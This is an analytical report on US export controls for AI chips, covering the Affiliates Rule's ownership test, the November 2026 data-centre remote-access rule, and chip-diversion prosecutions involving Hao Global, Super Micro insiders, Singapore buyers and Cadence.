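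China made matching moves. On 9 November 2026 it extended by two months its suspension of several measures, including export controls on 16 American entities, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Two weeks later it extended until 27 January its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

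Washington suspended the rule as a concession to Beijing, but Freshfields' *BIS Suspends the Affiliates Rule Expanding End User Export Controls* points out that the suspension applies to every company the rule would cover, not only Chinese ones. Subsidiaries of a listed Russian company also benefit.

The rule will return automatically in January 2027 unless BIS acts again. Paul Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* says the original suspension would also have ended with the licence requirements "snapping back".

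### What sellers must do in the meantime

While the suspension lasts, the old standard applies and Red Flag 29 has no force. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated the day the suspension began), a listing does not automatically apply to the listed company's subsidiaries, parents or sister companies, but a company that acts as a front for a listed party is probably violating the EAR, whoever owns it. If a seller knows that a buyer is affiliated with a listed party, BIS encourages the seller to make sure that the buyer is a separate legal entity and that the goods will not end up with the listed party.

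BIS has been inconsistent about foreign sales offices. The Affiliates Rule states that the old standard did not cover a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, but the FAQs state that branches are part of the listed company and that listed companies face the restrictions wherever they are. A seller would be wise to follow the FAQs, which are stricter and more recent.

Other red flags still apply. A new customer may share senior managers or technical leaders with a listed company, or may want a product that the seller designed for an existing or former customer now on the Entity List. Either sign can reveal a relationship with a listed company without the seller having to work out an ownership percentage.

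The suspension doesn't remove every risk from past sales either, because BIS didn't retroactively cancel the rule, which was in force from 29 September to 9 November 2025. During those weeks, a temporary licence allowed sales to affiliates in many allied countries and to some joint ventures elsewhere, but not to a listed group's wholly owned subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

When BIS introduced the rule, it made an exception for goods already on their way, which had to arrive by 29 October 2025. If BIS makes no broader exception when the rule returns, an order that a server maker signs in December 2026 for February delivery could need a licence by the time the servers are ready. The maker would do better to ask for shareholders' percentages when it takes the order.

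### Three buyers in Madrid

The ownership test and the headquarters test can produce different results for the same company. The ownership test depends on whether the buyer's owners are listed, wherever those owners are based. It applies to all goods covered by the owners' listings, not only to advanced computing items.

Suppose that the California maker has orders for AI servers from three companies in Madrid, all run from Spain, and that their owners' listings cover everything subject to the EAR.

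| Owner of the Madrid company | Headquarters test | Ownership test | Licence during the suspension? | Licence if the rule returns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A listed group in Shenzhen owns 100% | Caught | Caught | Yes | Yes, on both grounds |
| An unlisted group in Shenzhen, with no listed owners, owns 100% | Caught | Not caught | Yes | Yes |
| A listed company based in Istanbul, with no parent of its own, owns 60% | Not caught | Caught | No | Yes |

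For AI servers, the suspension changes the licence requirement only for the third company. The first still needs a licence because its parent is in Shenzhen. A seller that stops checking ownership because the Affiliates Rule is suspended could therefore ship unlawfully to a Chinese company's subsidiary.

The suspension also matters to the first company for ordinary goods. The headquarters test doesn't cover cooling pumps or office computers, so during the suspension the maker can generally sell them to the listed group's subsidiary without a licence, provided they aren't ultimately for the group. If the rule returns, those goods will need a licence too.

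The ownership test can also give a clearer result than the headquarters test. If the Madrid company's listed owners, with 30 and 25 per cent, are both Chinese and the Spanish family runs the business, their combined ownership is 55 per cent. The result of the headquarters test may be unclear, because it is uncertain whether either minority owner counts as the "ultimate parent".

### The cost of compliance

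Exporters' main objection is that they can't find out who owns their customers. Before the rule, a small firm could screen a customer by typing its name into the government's free Consolidated Screening List. That tool doesn't show who owns a company, as Kelley Drye's *Decoding BIS's New 50 Percent Rule* points out, so firms would have to rely on commercial screening tools. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) adds that mostly larger international companies had paid for these tools, and that none of the tools has complete ownership data. The law firm doubts that full compliance would be feasible if BIS penalised a seller that had used a good tool and still missed a listed owner.

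BIS anticipated this objection, saying that companies should already be doing this analysis for OFAC. That is a fair answer for large American exporters but a weaker one for a foreign reseller with little exposure to US sanctions. BIS's rule is also harder to apply than OFAC's because it adds up the stakes held by parties on three lists.

BIS also estimated that the rule would produce only 245 extra licence applications a year. At its figure of 29.4 minutes per application, all exporters together would spend about 120 hours a year filling in forms. The estimate leaves out most of the work, which is investigating the thousands of customers that turn out to have no listed owners.

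The objection is much weaker for AI chips. A maker with a $60 million server order already has to trace the buyer's owners to find where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and recording each owner's percentage adds little work. The burden falls mainly on firms that sell cheap parts to many small customers.

### The case for the rule

BIS called the old standard "a significant loophole" in its press release, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). A listed company could set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS could list it, because BIS had to discover the subsidiary, get the committee's agreement and publish another rule. Kharon, which sells screening data and so has a commercial interest in ownership checks, found that one company in a network linked to the listed firm Beijing E-Science was set up one week after the listing, though the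 timing alone doesn't prove evasion.

Kharon's research also points to a weakness in the rule. It describes listed people who transfer ownership to relatives or close associates while the companies keep the same addresses and overlapping functions. Shares held by unlisted relatives or associates do not count towards the 50 per cent threshold. The rule works best against a listed group that keeps its subsidiaries in its own name. A group determined to hide its ownership can reduce its stake to 49 per cent or find a friendly shareholder to hold the shares. BIS then has to rely on the red flags for minority stakes and shared managers, which require judgement and have no clear threshold.

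## The November 2026 rule on data centres and who rents from them

A Chinese company can use American chips abroad by renting them. Suppose a Spanish family owns the Madrid company and runs it from Spain. The California maker can answer every question about headquarters and ownership, ship the 200 servers, and later learn that a company in Shenzhen uses them all day over the internet. Before 19 November 2026, the maker would usually not have needed a licence for such a shipment.

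On that date BIS put an interim final rule into force that makes the data centre's own customers relevant to the sale. (The "SI" items in its text are AI chips and the goods that contain them.)

### Why renting was not an export

In a 2009 opinion, BIS said that renting out computing power is not an export, which fits its definition of an export as a shipment or transmission. A customer in Shenzhen who logs in to a server in Madrid gets the results of a calculation, but the chip stays in Madrid. Wiley Rein notes that BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014 and took a similar view of software. A foreign user could run a program on an American server without causing an export, as long as the user couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

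After October 2022, a data centre could let a Shenzhen company use a chip remotely, even though nobody could ship the same chip to Shenzhen without a licence.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself. Latham & Watkins explains in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* that many people saw a gap in BIS's existing powers. The House of Representatives passed a version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). After the House passed a revised version in January 2026, the Crowell & Moring lawyer Wise (2026) told companies in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* to expect closer scrutiny of cloud services for foreign users.

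BIS acted in November without the bill by attaching the licence requirement to the chips, which it already regulates, and making the requirement depend on who will use them remotely. A company could argue that BIS has done indirectly what Congress has not yet authorised. BIS has a reasonable answer, because the Export Control Reform Act allows it to restrict exports for threatening "end uses" as well as exports to threatening people. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

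The rule therefore appears to leave out data centres in the United States. If the California maker sells its servers to a company in Nevada that rents them to a Shenzhen customer, the chips never leave the country, so there is no export to license. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case.

The rule's authorship is also unusual. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS will still have to interpret it for exporters and enforce it.

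### What section 744.24 requires

The new section 744.24 of the EAR applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced computing items. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the items are going to a data centre that will give "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000.

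The rule depends on where a data centre's customers are based, so it can cover a data centre in any foreign country, such as one in Madrid. Some early coverage, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), wrongly described the restrictions as applying to data centres located in countries under US arms embargoes.

The word "indirect" covers use through middlemen. A Shenzhen company might rent from a cloud broker in Singapore, which rents from the Madrid data centre. The broker is then the Madrid company's only customer, but the Shenzhen company's use still counts. The control also covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen group, which flag 11 in the May 2025 guidance did not cover.

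Section 744.24 requires knowledge, while BIS can enforce the headquarters requirement for .a chips without showing what the seller knew. Section 744.24 is therefore less strict with an honest supplier. If the Madrid company gives the maker a convincing but false list of tenants, the maker has not violated section 744.24. A maker that never asks about tenants, or accepts "various international clients" as an answer, has much less protection.

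Foreign manufacturers often rely on the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, under which a product made abroad can fall outside the regulations if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers can't use those provisions if they know the chips are for one of these data centres.

### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent a large number of chips in Madrid to recommend products to its customers.

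But the same chips can train a language model at night. A data centre's operator knows how much computing power a tenant uses but may not know what the tenant is computing, and many tenants would object if it tried to look. Before relying on the exception, a careful operator would want the tenant to promise in its contract to run only the work the exception covers, and would want a way to check. Checking requires information about the tenant's work, which no company register contains.

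### How many chips reach the threshold

The number of chips depends on the model. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, excluding the extra speed Nvidia advertises for sparse data. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of about 15,800. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion such operations a second, for a TPP of about 36,000. The table also includes a chip with a TPP of 21,000, the limit in BIS's January 2026 policy for sales to China.

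| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 95 |
| A chip at the January 2026 limit | 21,000 | 572 | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 | 42 |

The number of chips will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

At roughly 10 kilowatts each, 95 H200 servers draw a little under 1 megawatt. B200 servers draw around 14 kilowatts each, so 42 of them need about 0.6 megawatts. A data centre can therefore exceed the new threshold with a tenth or less of the 10 megawatts at which BIS, in its May 2025 guidance, tells sellers to look harder at a site.

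The 10-megawatt mark measures how much equipment a building can power, which an engineer can check by visiting, while the TPP threshold measures how much of the computing goes to customers based in China and similar countries. A 100-megawatt site with a few small Chinese tenants can therefore be below the TPP threshold, and a 1-megawatt site with a single Chinese tenant can be above it. A seller can't tell from the size of the order or the building whether a site is over the threshold.

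BIS wants to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models, and the threshold is low compared with the computing power such training needs. A TPP of 12,000,000 equals 750,000 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a realistic share for training, a customer would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* associates that amount with models such as GPT-4, and reports that the Diffusion Rule put the frontier at 10²⁶, which would take the same customer about ten years. Eight-bit arithmetic could halve both times. A Chinese company therefore can't train a frontier model with the computing power it can rent at a single site below the threshold.

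### Linked data centres

BIS counts "linked data centres" together, which makes it harder for a customer to get round the limit by renting smaller amounts at several sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 50 servers in Madrid and 50 in Lisbon can't count them separately if it runs them as one system.

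This should work fairly well against training, since the chips training a large model have to exchange data constantly, which is hard across unconnected sites. It works less well against running a finished model. A Chinese company could put copies of its model in 20 unconnected data centres, each below the threshold, and send each user's question to one of them. This is a gap because BIS wrote that it was concerned about both training and running advanced models.

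The way to calculate the total for a site with several Chinese tenants is also easy to misread, because BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies". An operator with three unrelated Chinese tenants, each using 5,000,000 TPP, would be below the threshold if it counted them separately but above it if it added them up, which is the cautious approach.

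Suppose the Madrid company has H200 servers, a Spanish owner and no other customers connected with China, and its supplier knows about the arrangement. The results would be as follows.

| Arrangement | TPP | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shenzhen company rents 90 servers | 11.4 million | No |
| It rents 100 servers | 12.7 million | Yes |
| Its Singapore subsidiary rents the 100 servers instead | 12.7 million | Yes |
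| It rents 50 servers in Madrid and 50 at a linked site in Lisbon | 12.7 million | Yes |
| It rents the same servers, but the sites are not linked | 6.3 million at each | No |
| It rents 100 servers and runs only a shopping recommender | 12.7 million | No |

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they supply to these customers from the rest. This is sensible advice, but a dishonest operator could also follow it to stay under the limit.

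### Tenants who arrive later

The maker can ask only about the tenants that the data centre has or expects when the servers ship. If the Madrid company signs its first Chinese customer in March 2027, six months after delivery, the licence requirement falls on the data centre's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer, even if the servers never move. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale.

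The maker has not violated section 744.24 if it had no reason to expect the Chinese tenant. But General Prohibition Ten would forbid it to repair the servers later if it knew that the Madrid company had begun the new service without a required licence. Makers that offer long maintenance contracts therefore have a reason to ask about tenants more than once.

Data centres that were already supplying this much computing power before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS wrote that they must "obtain" a licence by then, so applying on the last day is not enough, and an operator could miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

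That is an unusual threat for a regulator that can impose large fines. One explanation is that continuing an existing service involves no new export, reexport or transfer, so BIS may have no shipment to penalise. But BIS can make it very hard for the operator to buy more chips, which could be worse than a fine for a data centre that replaces its servers every few years.

The deadline is also much stricter than BIS's position six months earlier. The May 2026 allowance for bona fide operators concerned the headquarters requirement, so it doesn't clearly protect an operator that keeps serving Chinese tenants after February without a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* also reports the allowance.

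BIS will decide applications under section 744.24 case by case. A Malaysian data centre that wants to rent servers to a Shenzhen group therefore has a better chance of approval, on paper, than the group's own Malaysian subsidiary, which faces a presumption of denial if it tries to buy them. BIS may prefer independent operators because they can cut off a tenant that breaks the conditions, whereas a subsidiary is unlikely to cut off its parent. The difference in treatment also gives Chinese groups a reason to set up data centres that only look independent.

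### Looking for owners behind the tenants

Data centres and foreign chip factories, as well as chip exporters, must look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau.

The inquiry is wider than the licence requirement, which still depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Madrid data centre should use what it finds to check what a tenant says about itself. If a minority investor in Shenzhen appoints the chief executive of a Singapore cloud company, the data centre needs better evidence that the company runs its business from Singapore.

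"Persons" can include individuals as well as companies, so the inquiry would also identify a woman in Shenzhen who owns a company managed from Kuala Lumpur. BIS's summary of the rule gives no minimum ownership percentage. Taken literally, it would require a data centre to identify every Chinese shareholder of a large listed company, even those with a hundred shares, which is impossible. A reasonable operator would focus on stakes large enough to give influence and on other signs of control, such as loans or the right to appoint directors.

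The biggest change is that data centres must now investigate their tenants, and chip makers must judge whether they have done so. Before November, the maker investigated the data centre, which could largely ignore who owned its tenants. Each intermediary between the data centre and the end user adds another layer to investigate. If the tenant is a cloud broker with 400 customers, somebody has to find out which of them are Chinese and how much computing power they use.

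Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips they make for other companies are .a chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show this if the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is based in certain places. Without these requirements, a designer that conceals its parent could have a factory make restricted chips for it, without buying any from Nvidia.

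BIS does not appear to have added a red flag about remote users to the "Know Your Customer" guidance, since neither its summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions one. A data centre that wants a list of warning signs for its tenants therefore still has to adapt one that BIS wrote mainly for people who ship goods.

### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

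The rule has a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which applies regardless of Chinese customers or the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. A supplier therefore needs a licence to fill a Malaysian hospital group's order for two servers for its own research. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

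The licence requirement excludes companies with an American headquarters or parent, so similar buyers can be treated differently. Suppose a cloud company headquartered in Texas and a Malaysian competitor are both building data centres in Johor, and each orders 200 servers. The maker can ship to the Texan company without a licence under this requirement. It has to apply for a licence and wait before shipping to the Malaysian company, even if that company has never had a Chinese shareholder or customer.

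American buyers therefore have more to gain than before from answering truthfully about their headquarters. Proving that its parent is American can save the Texan company months, so it has good reason to hand over its records quickly.

Dishonest buyers have the same reason to pose as American. An American registration certificate is no better evidence than a Singapore one, and journalists have reported that Chinese interests control some US-registered buyers. The seller also bears more risk here than under section 744.24, because the five-country requirement applies regardless of what the seller knows. A chip maker that believes a forged record of an American parent may therefore still have made an unlicensed export.

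The exclusion also doesn't lift the control on data centres, since knowing that a company has an American parent doesn't reveal who will use its servers. If the Texan company rents 100 H200 servers in Johor to a Shenzhen customer, the company is exempt from the requirement for Malaysia, but a maker that knows of the plan still needs a licence under section 744.24.

### Objections from lawyers and industry

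BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments. Johnson reports that it relied on the 2018 act to do so. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect and only four weeks before existing services need licences. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for comment. BIS could defend the lack of prior consultation by arguing that a long public process would have given Chinese companies time to fill data centres before the rule applied. It could also point out that it eased the rule's introduction with the 90-day period and a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

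Morrison Foerster's stronger objection is that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has a strong argument that the service itself was lawful. Wiley Rein supports this argument, writing that US export controls did not stop data centres from providing such access before the rule. The argument does not excuse an operator that obtained its chips unlawfully or knew a customer was working on weapons.

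Industry groups had already objected to Congress's bill. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that they and some foreign governments were wary of giving Washington sweeping power over a cross-border service. BIS's rule is narrower, with a threshold and an exemption for recommenders. But a Spanish company with a Spanish data centre may still need Washington's permission to take on a tenant, which is a large claim of authority over business between foreigners.

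John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would close loopholes China had exploited for years. He added that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That was true of the most powerful chips, but since January BIS had been willing to consider applications to sell H200s directly to Chinese companies. A Shenzhen company could therefore need one kind of licence to receive H200s at home, while its supplier could need another kind to let it rent them in Madrid.

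### Objections from the affected countries

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). At the time, both governments were still observing their trade truce, which was due to end on 10 January. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports only that Singapore was reviewing the rule.

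Malaysia has more to lose from the rule than most countries. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Shares in MN Holdings, a company exposed to the industry, fell by as much as 19 per cent during the day on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which cites The Edge Malaysia. The fall shows that investors were alarmed, but a one-day low is poor evidence of what the rule will cost.

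Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the rule and asked Washington to explain it. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he wanted more detail on the licensing requirements and on data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia would notify its 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had formally communicated the requirements. The rule was in force by the day after he spoke. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a similar call for guidance and support for companies.

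BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It might respond with import restrictions, stricter export controls on the country, or Entity List designations for the foreign companies involved. Malaysia could therefore face such measures for failing to stop diversion, even though the licence requirement is American and applies to sellers that may have no office in Malaysia.

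On 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the controls without knowing who was importing the chips, and he asked the United States for the names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). American officials could fairly reply that Malaysia approved the 117 projects and can demand records from their operators. But an operator may only house machines that someone else owns, and the importer may be a reseller that has since passed them on. Licence applications and sellers' reports should give BIS more of these names from now on. For chips that arrived without a licence before 19 November, BIS may have to ask the sellers, some of whom never learned the names.

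## Prosecutions over false end users and destinations

Since early 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought several cases over false answers to sellers about who would use their chips. Some defendants have admitted guilt, while others deny the charges or are fugitives. The best-documented seller, Cadence, sold design software rather than chips.

### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

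In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into people who bought Nvidia chips in the United States for customers in China. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

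The Wire China reports that two other men have pleaded not guilty. Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company and is charged with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York and is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods. The Wire China also reports that many of the chips were the model that the government had just decided to allow into China. The timing was awkward for the prosecutors, but the decision doesn't help the defendants much, because the chips needed a licence when they left the US.

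BIS agents described the purchases in two sworn complaints, which don't name Hao Global but describe a Houston company that smuggled the same chips in the same months. Special agent Fox (2025) writes in *Criminal Complaint* that this company bought at least $60 million of chips from a "U.S. Global Technology Company". In March 2025 the Houston company arranged to collect chips from the seller's distribution centre, and the chips reached a New York warehouse the next day.

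The seller therefore saw an American customer that collected its own goods. Truthful answers to questions about the customer's headquarters and owner would have been reassuring, because the company was in Texas and its owner, according to CyberScoop, is a naturalised US citizen. The money from China went to the customer first, so the customer's bank was better placed than the seller to notice it.

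The seller could more usefully have asked where a Houston company would put the chips. At the price in the Madrid example, $60 million buys 200 servers, which draw about 2 megawatts. A buyer that planned to run them would need a data centre, and one that planned to resell them should have been able to name its customers. Hsu might have lied, and the seller may have received several smaller orders that seemed less unusual.

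The Justice Department's announcement mentions no inquiry by the seller or charge against it. Because the sale was domestic, the seller's liability would depend largely on whether it knew that an unlawful export would follow.

According to special agent O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a logistics company in China sent the warehouse company orders that gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but left out the usual description of their contents. The Chinese company also arranged for people to visit and "test" the goods. At least once, a representative of the warehouse company watched them, saw Nvidia's name on everything and took photographs, which agents later received. By 12 May 2025 an undercover agent was in the building, and BIS detained the chips soon afterwards.

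One of the visitors, whom Gong had allegedly hired to disguise the goods, told agents that Gong never explained why. The worker suspected that "it was not a good thing", having seen videos saying that such chips could not go to China. That suspicion is close to awareness of a high probability, which BIS counts as knowledge. But the worker was also hiding the maker's name, which is far stronger evidence of knowledge than a blank field on an order form.

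### Super Micro's servers and a buyer in Southeast Asia

Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, did investigate the customer at the centre of a much larger case, but prosecutors allege that people inside the company got around its checks.

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors unsealed charges in New York against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", ordered servers as if for its own use and then sent them to customers in China. In 2024 and 2025, the company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips such as the H200 and B200.

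In the March announcement, $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought, though press reports often give it as the value of the diverted servers. The department's firmer figure for diversion is at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025. Those were the last weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. Its worldwide licence requirement would have covered Company-1, which may explain the hurry.

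The defendants are charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. Chang remains a fugitive.

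Prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, on 8 December, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao, who owns a Chinese electronics company, allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers, and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes the attorney general's claim that Shao used his companies "as a front" for the real buyers. Shao is also a fugitive. Megaspeed, which is not charged in the case, has described its business as lawful.

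Company-1's growing orders worried Super Micro's compliance team. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment's account of what followed. The team held up shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. They allegedly tried to deceive a Commerce Department inspector in the same way that December.

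The compliance team was right to ask about space, because $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers at $300,000 each, and that many servers draw roughly 83 megawatts before cooling. Few companies have that much capacity, and one that does has no obvious reason to leave servers in a warehouse, where they lose value as newer models come out. An auditor who found every box in place could still have asked why the machines weren't switched on.

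Super Micro also stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025. Prosecutors say Sun then told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's compliance process, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If this is true, the compliance team correctly refused Megaspeed and then received the same demand under the Japanese company's name.

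Super Micro presents itself as a victim. Its statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), noted that it was not a defendant, and The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that the company now blames "three rogue individuals". That description is fair if the allegations are true, but it may not settle the company's liability. Liaw was a senior vice president as well as a director, so BIS could treat what Liaw knew as the company's knowledge. Super Micro could answer that an executive who is deceiving the company isn't sharing knowledge with it. BIS might not need to win that argument, since some civil violations don't require knowledge.

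### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore's prosecutors have avoided many of these questions by charging people with lying to the sellers.

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Three men appeared in court the next day. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, had worked at the technology company Aperia Cloud Services. Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* reports that they allegedly told Dell and Super Micro in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised end users. Prosecutors added the charge concerning Super Micro in March, after finding more evidence (Chua, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, 2025).

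The third man, Li, allegedly told Super Micro in 2023 that the end user would be Luxuriate Your Life, a company he controlled. He also faces a charge of using a bank account without authorisation.

In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth individual charged in relation to the case involving fraud* (2026) states that she allegedly conspired with Wei and Woon to tell Dell, between November 2023 and February 2025, that Aperia International would use the servers itself.

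The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. Minister K Shanmugam said investigators did not know for certain whether the servers had gone any further (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). That would be a serious gap in a case about unlicensed exports to China, but it matters much less in a fraud case, where prosecutors have to show that the buyers dishonestly misdescribed who would get the servers.

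End-user certificates can therefore help prosecutors, even though they are poor evidence of where chips will go because a dishonest buyer can sign one in a minute. If a buyer signs a false certificate, prosecutors in a country with no duty to enforce American export rules may be able to charge the buyer under their own fraud law. They have less evidence if the seller never asked for a certificate.

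The approach also treats Dell and Super Micro as the deceived parties, but that doesn't prove they were careful. When a company called Luxuriate Your Life orders AI servers, the seller has reason to at least ask about its business. A name alone proves nothing, since many technology companies have silly names, but BIS describes this sort of mismatch in its example of a bakery that orders lasers.

### Cadence and the customer with another name

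Cadence is the only established supplier in these cases that has itself admitted breaking the law. Its customer, Central South CAD Center, was really China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS reports that Cadence admitted 56 violations between September 2015 and September 2020, involving goods and technology worth $45.3 million. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in total to resolve the case, about three times the value of the sales.

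The case shows that a name check can miss a listed customer. BIS listed the university in February 2015, and Cadence's export control officer sent an email about it the same day, according to Fenwick's *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*. But BIS did not add further names for the university, including Central South CAD Center, until 2019 and 2022, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025). Until at least 2019, a search of the list for the customer's name would have found nothing.

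Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary concealed who the customer was, according to Cadence's statement of facts, cited in Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*. Cadence ended the relationship in September 2020 because of the customer's connection with the university, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*.

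### Which red flags the facts matched

Most of these sales began before BIS published the red flags that best fit them, namely Red Flag 21 in December 2024 and those in its May 2025 chip guidance, but the general duty to inquire is much older.

| Company | What it could see | Closest red flag | Published in time? | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global's supplier | Large purchases by a small Houston company | Red Flag 21, on an uncertain user; flag 5, on an unknown address | Red Flag 21 for the later sales; flag 5 only at the very end | None described |
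| The warehouse company | Pallets of Nvidia goods with no description, on orders from China | No close match in the chip guidance, which addresses sellers | No | A representative watched an inspection and later spoke to agents |
| Super Micro, selling to Company-1 | Rapidly growing orders and doubtful data-centre capacity | Flags 2 and 10 | Only for the later sales | Holds and audits, which insiders allegedly defeated |
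| Super Micro, selling to Li's company | A buyer whose name did not suggest a need for AI servers | The bakery example | Yes | It received a statement about the end user |
| Cadence | An address close to the university's and no internet presence | Flags 4 and 7 | No | A request for a letter, after years of sales |

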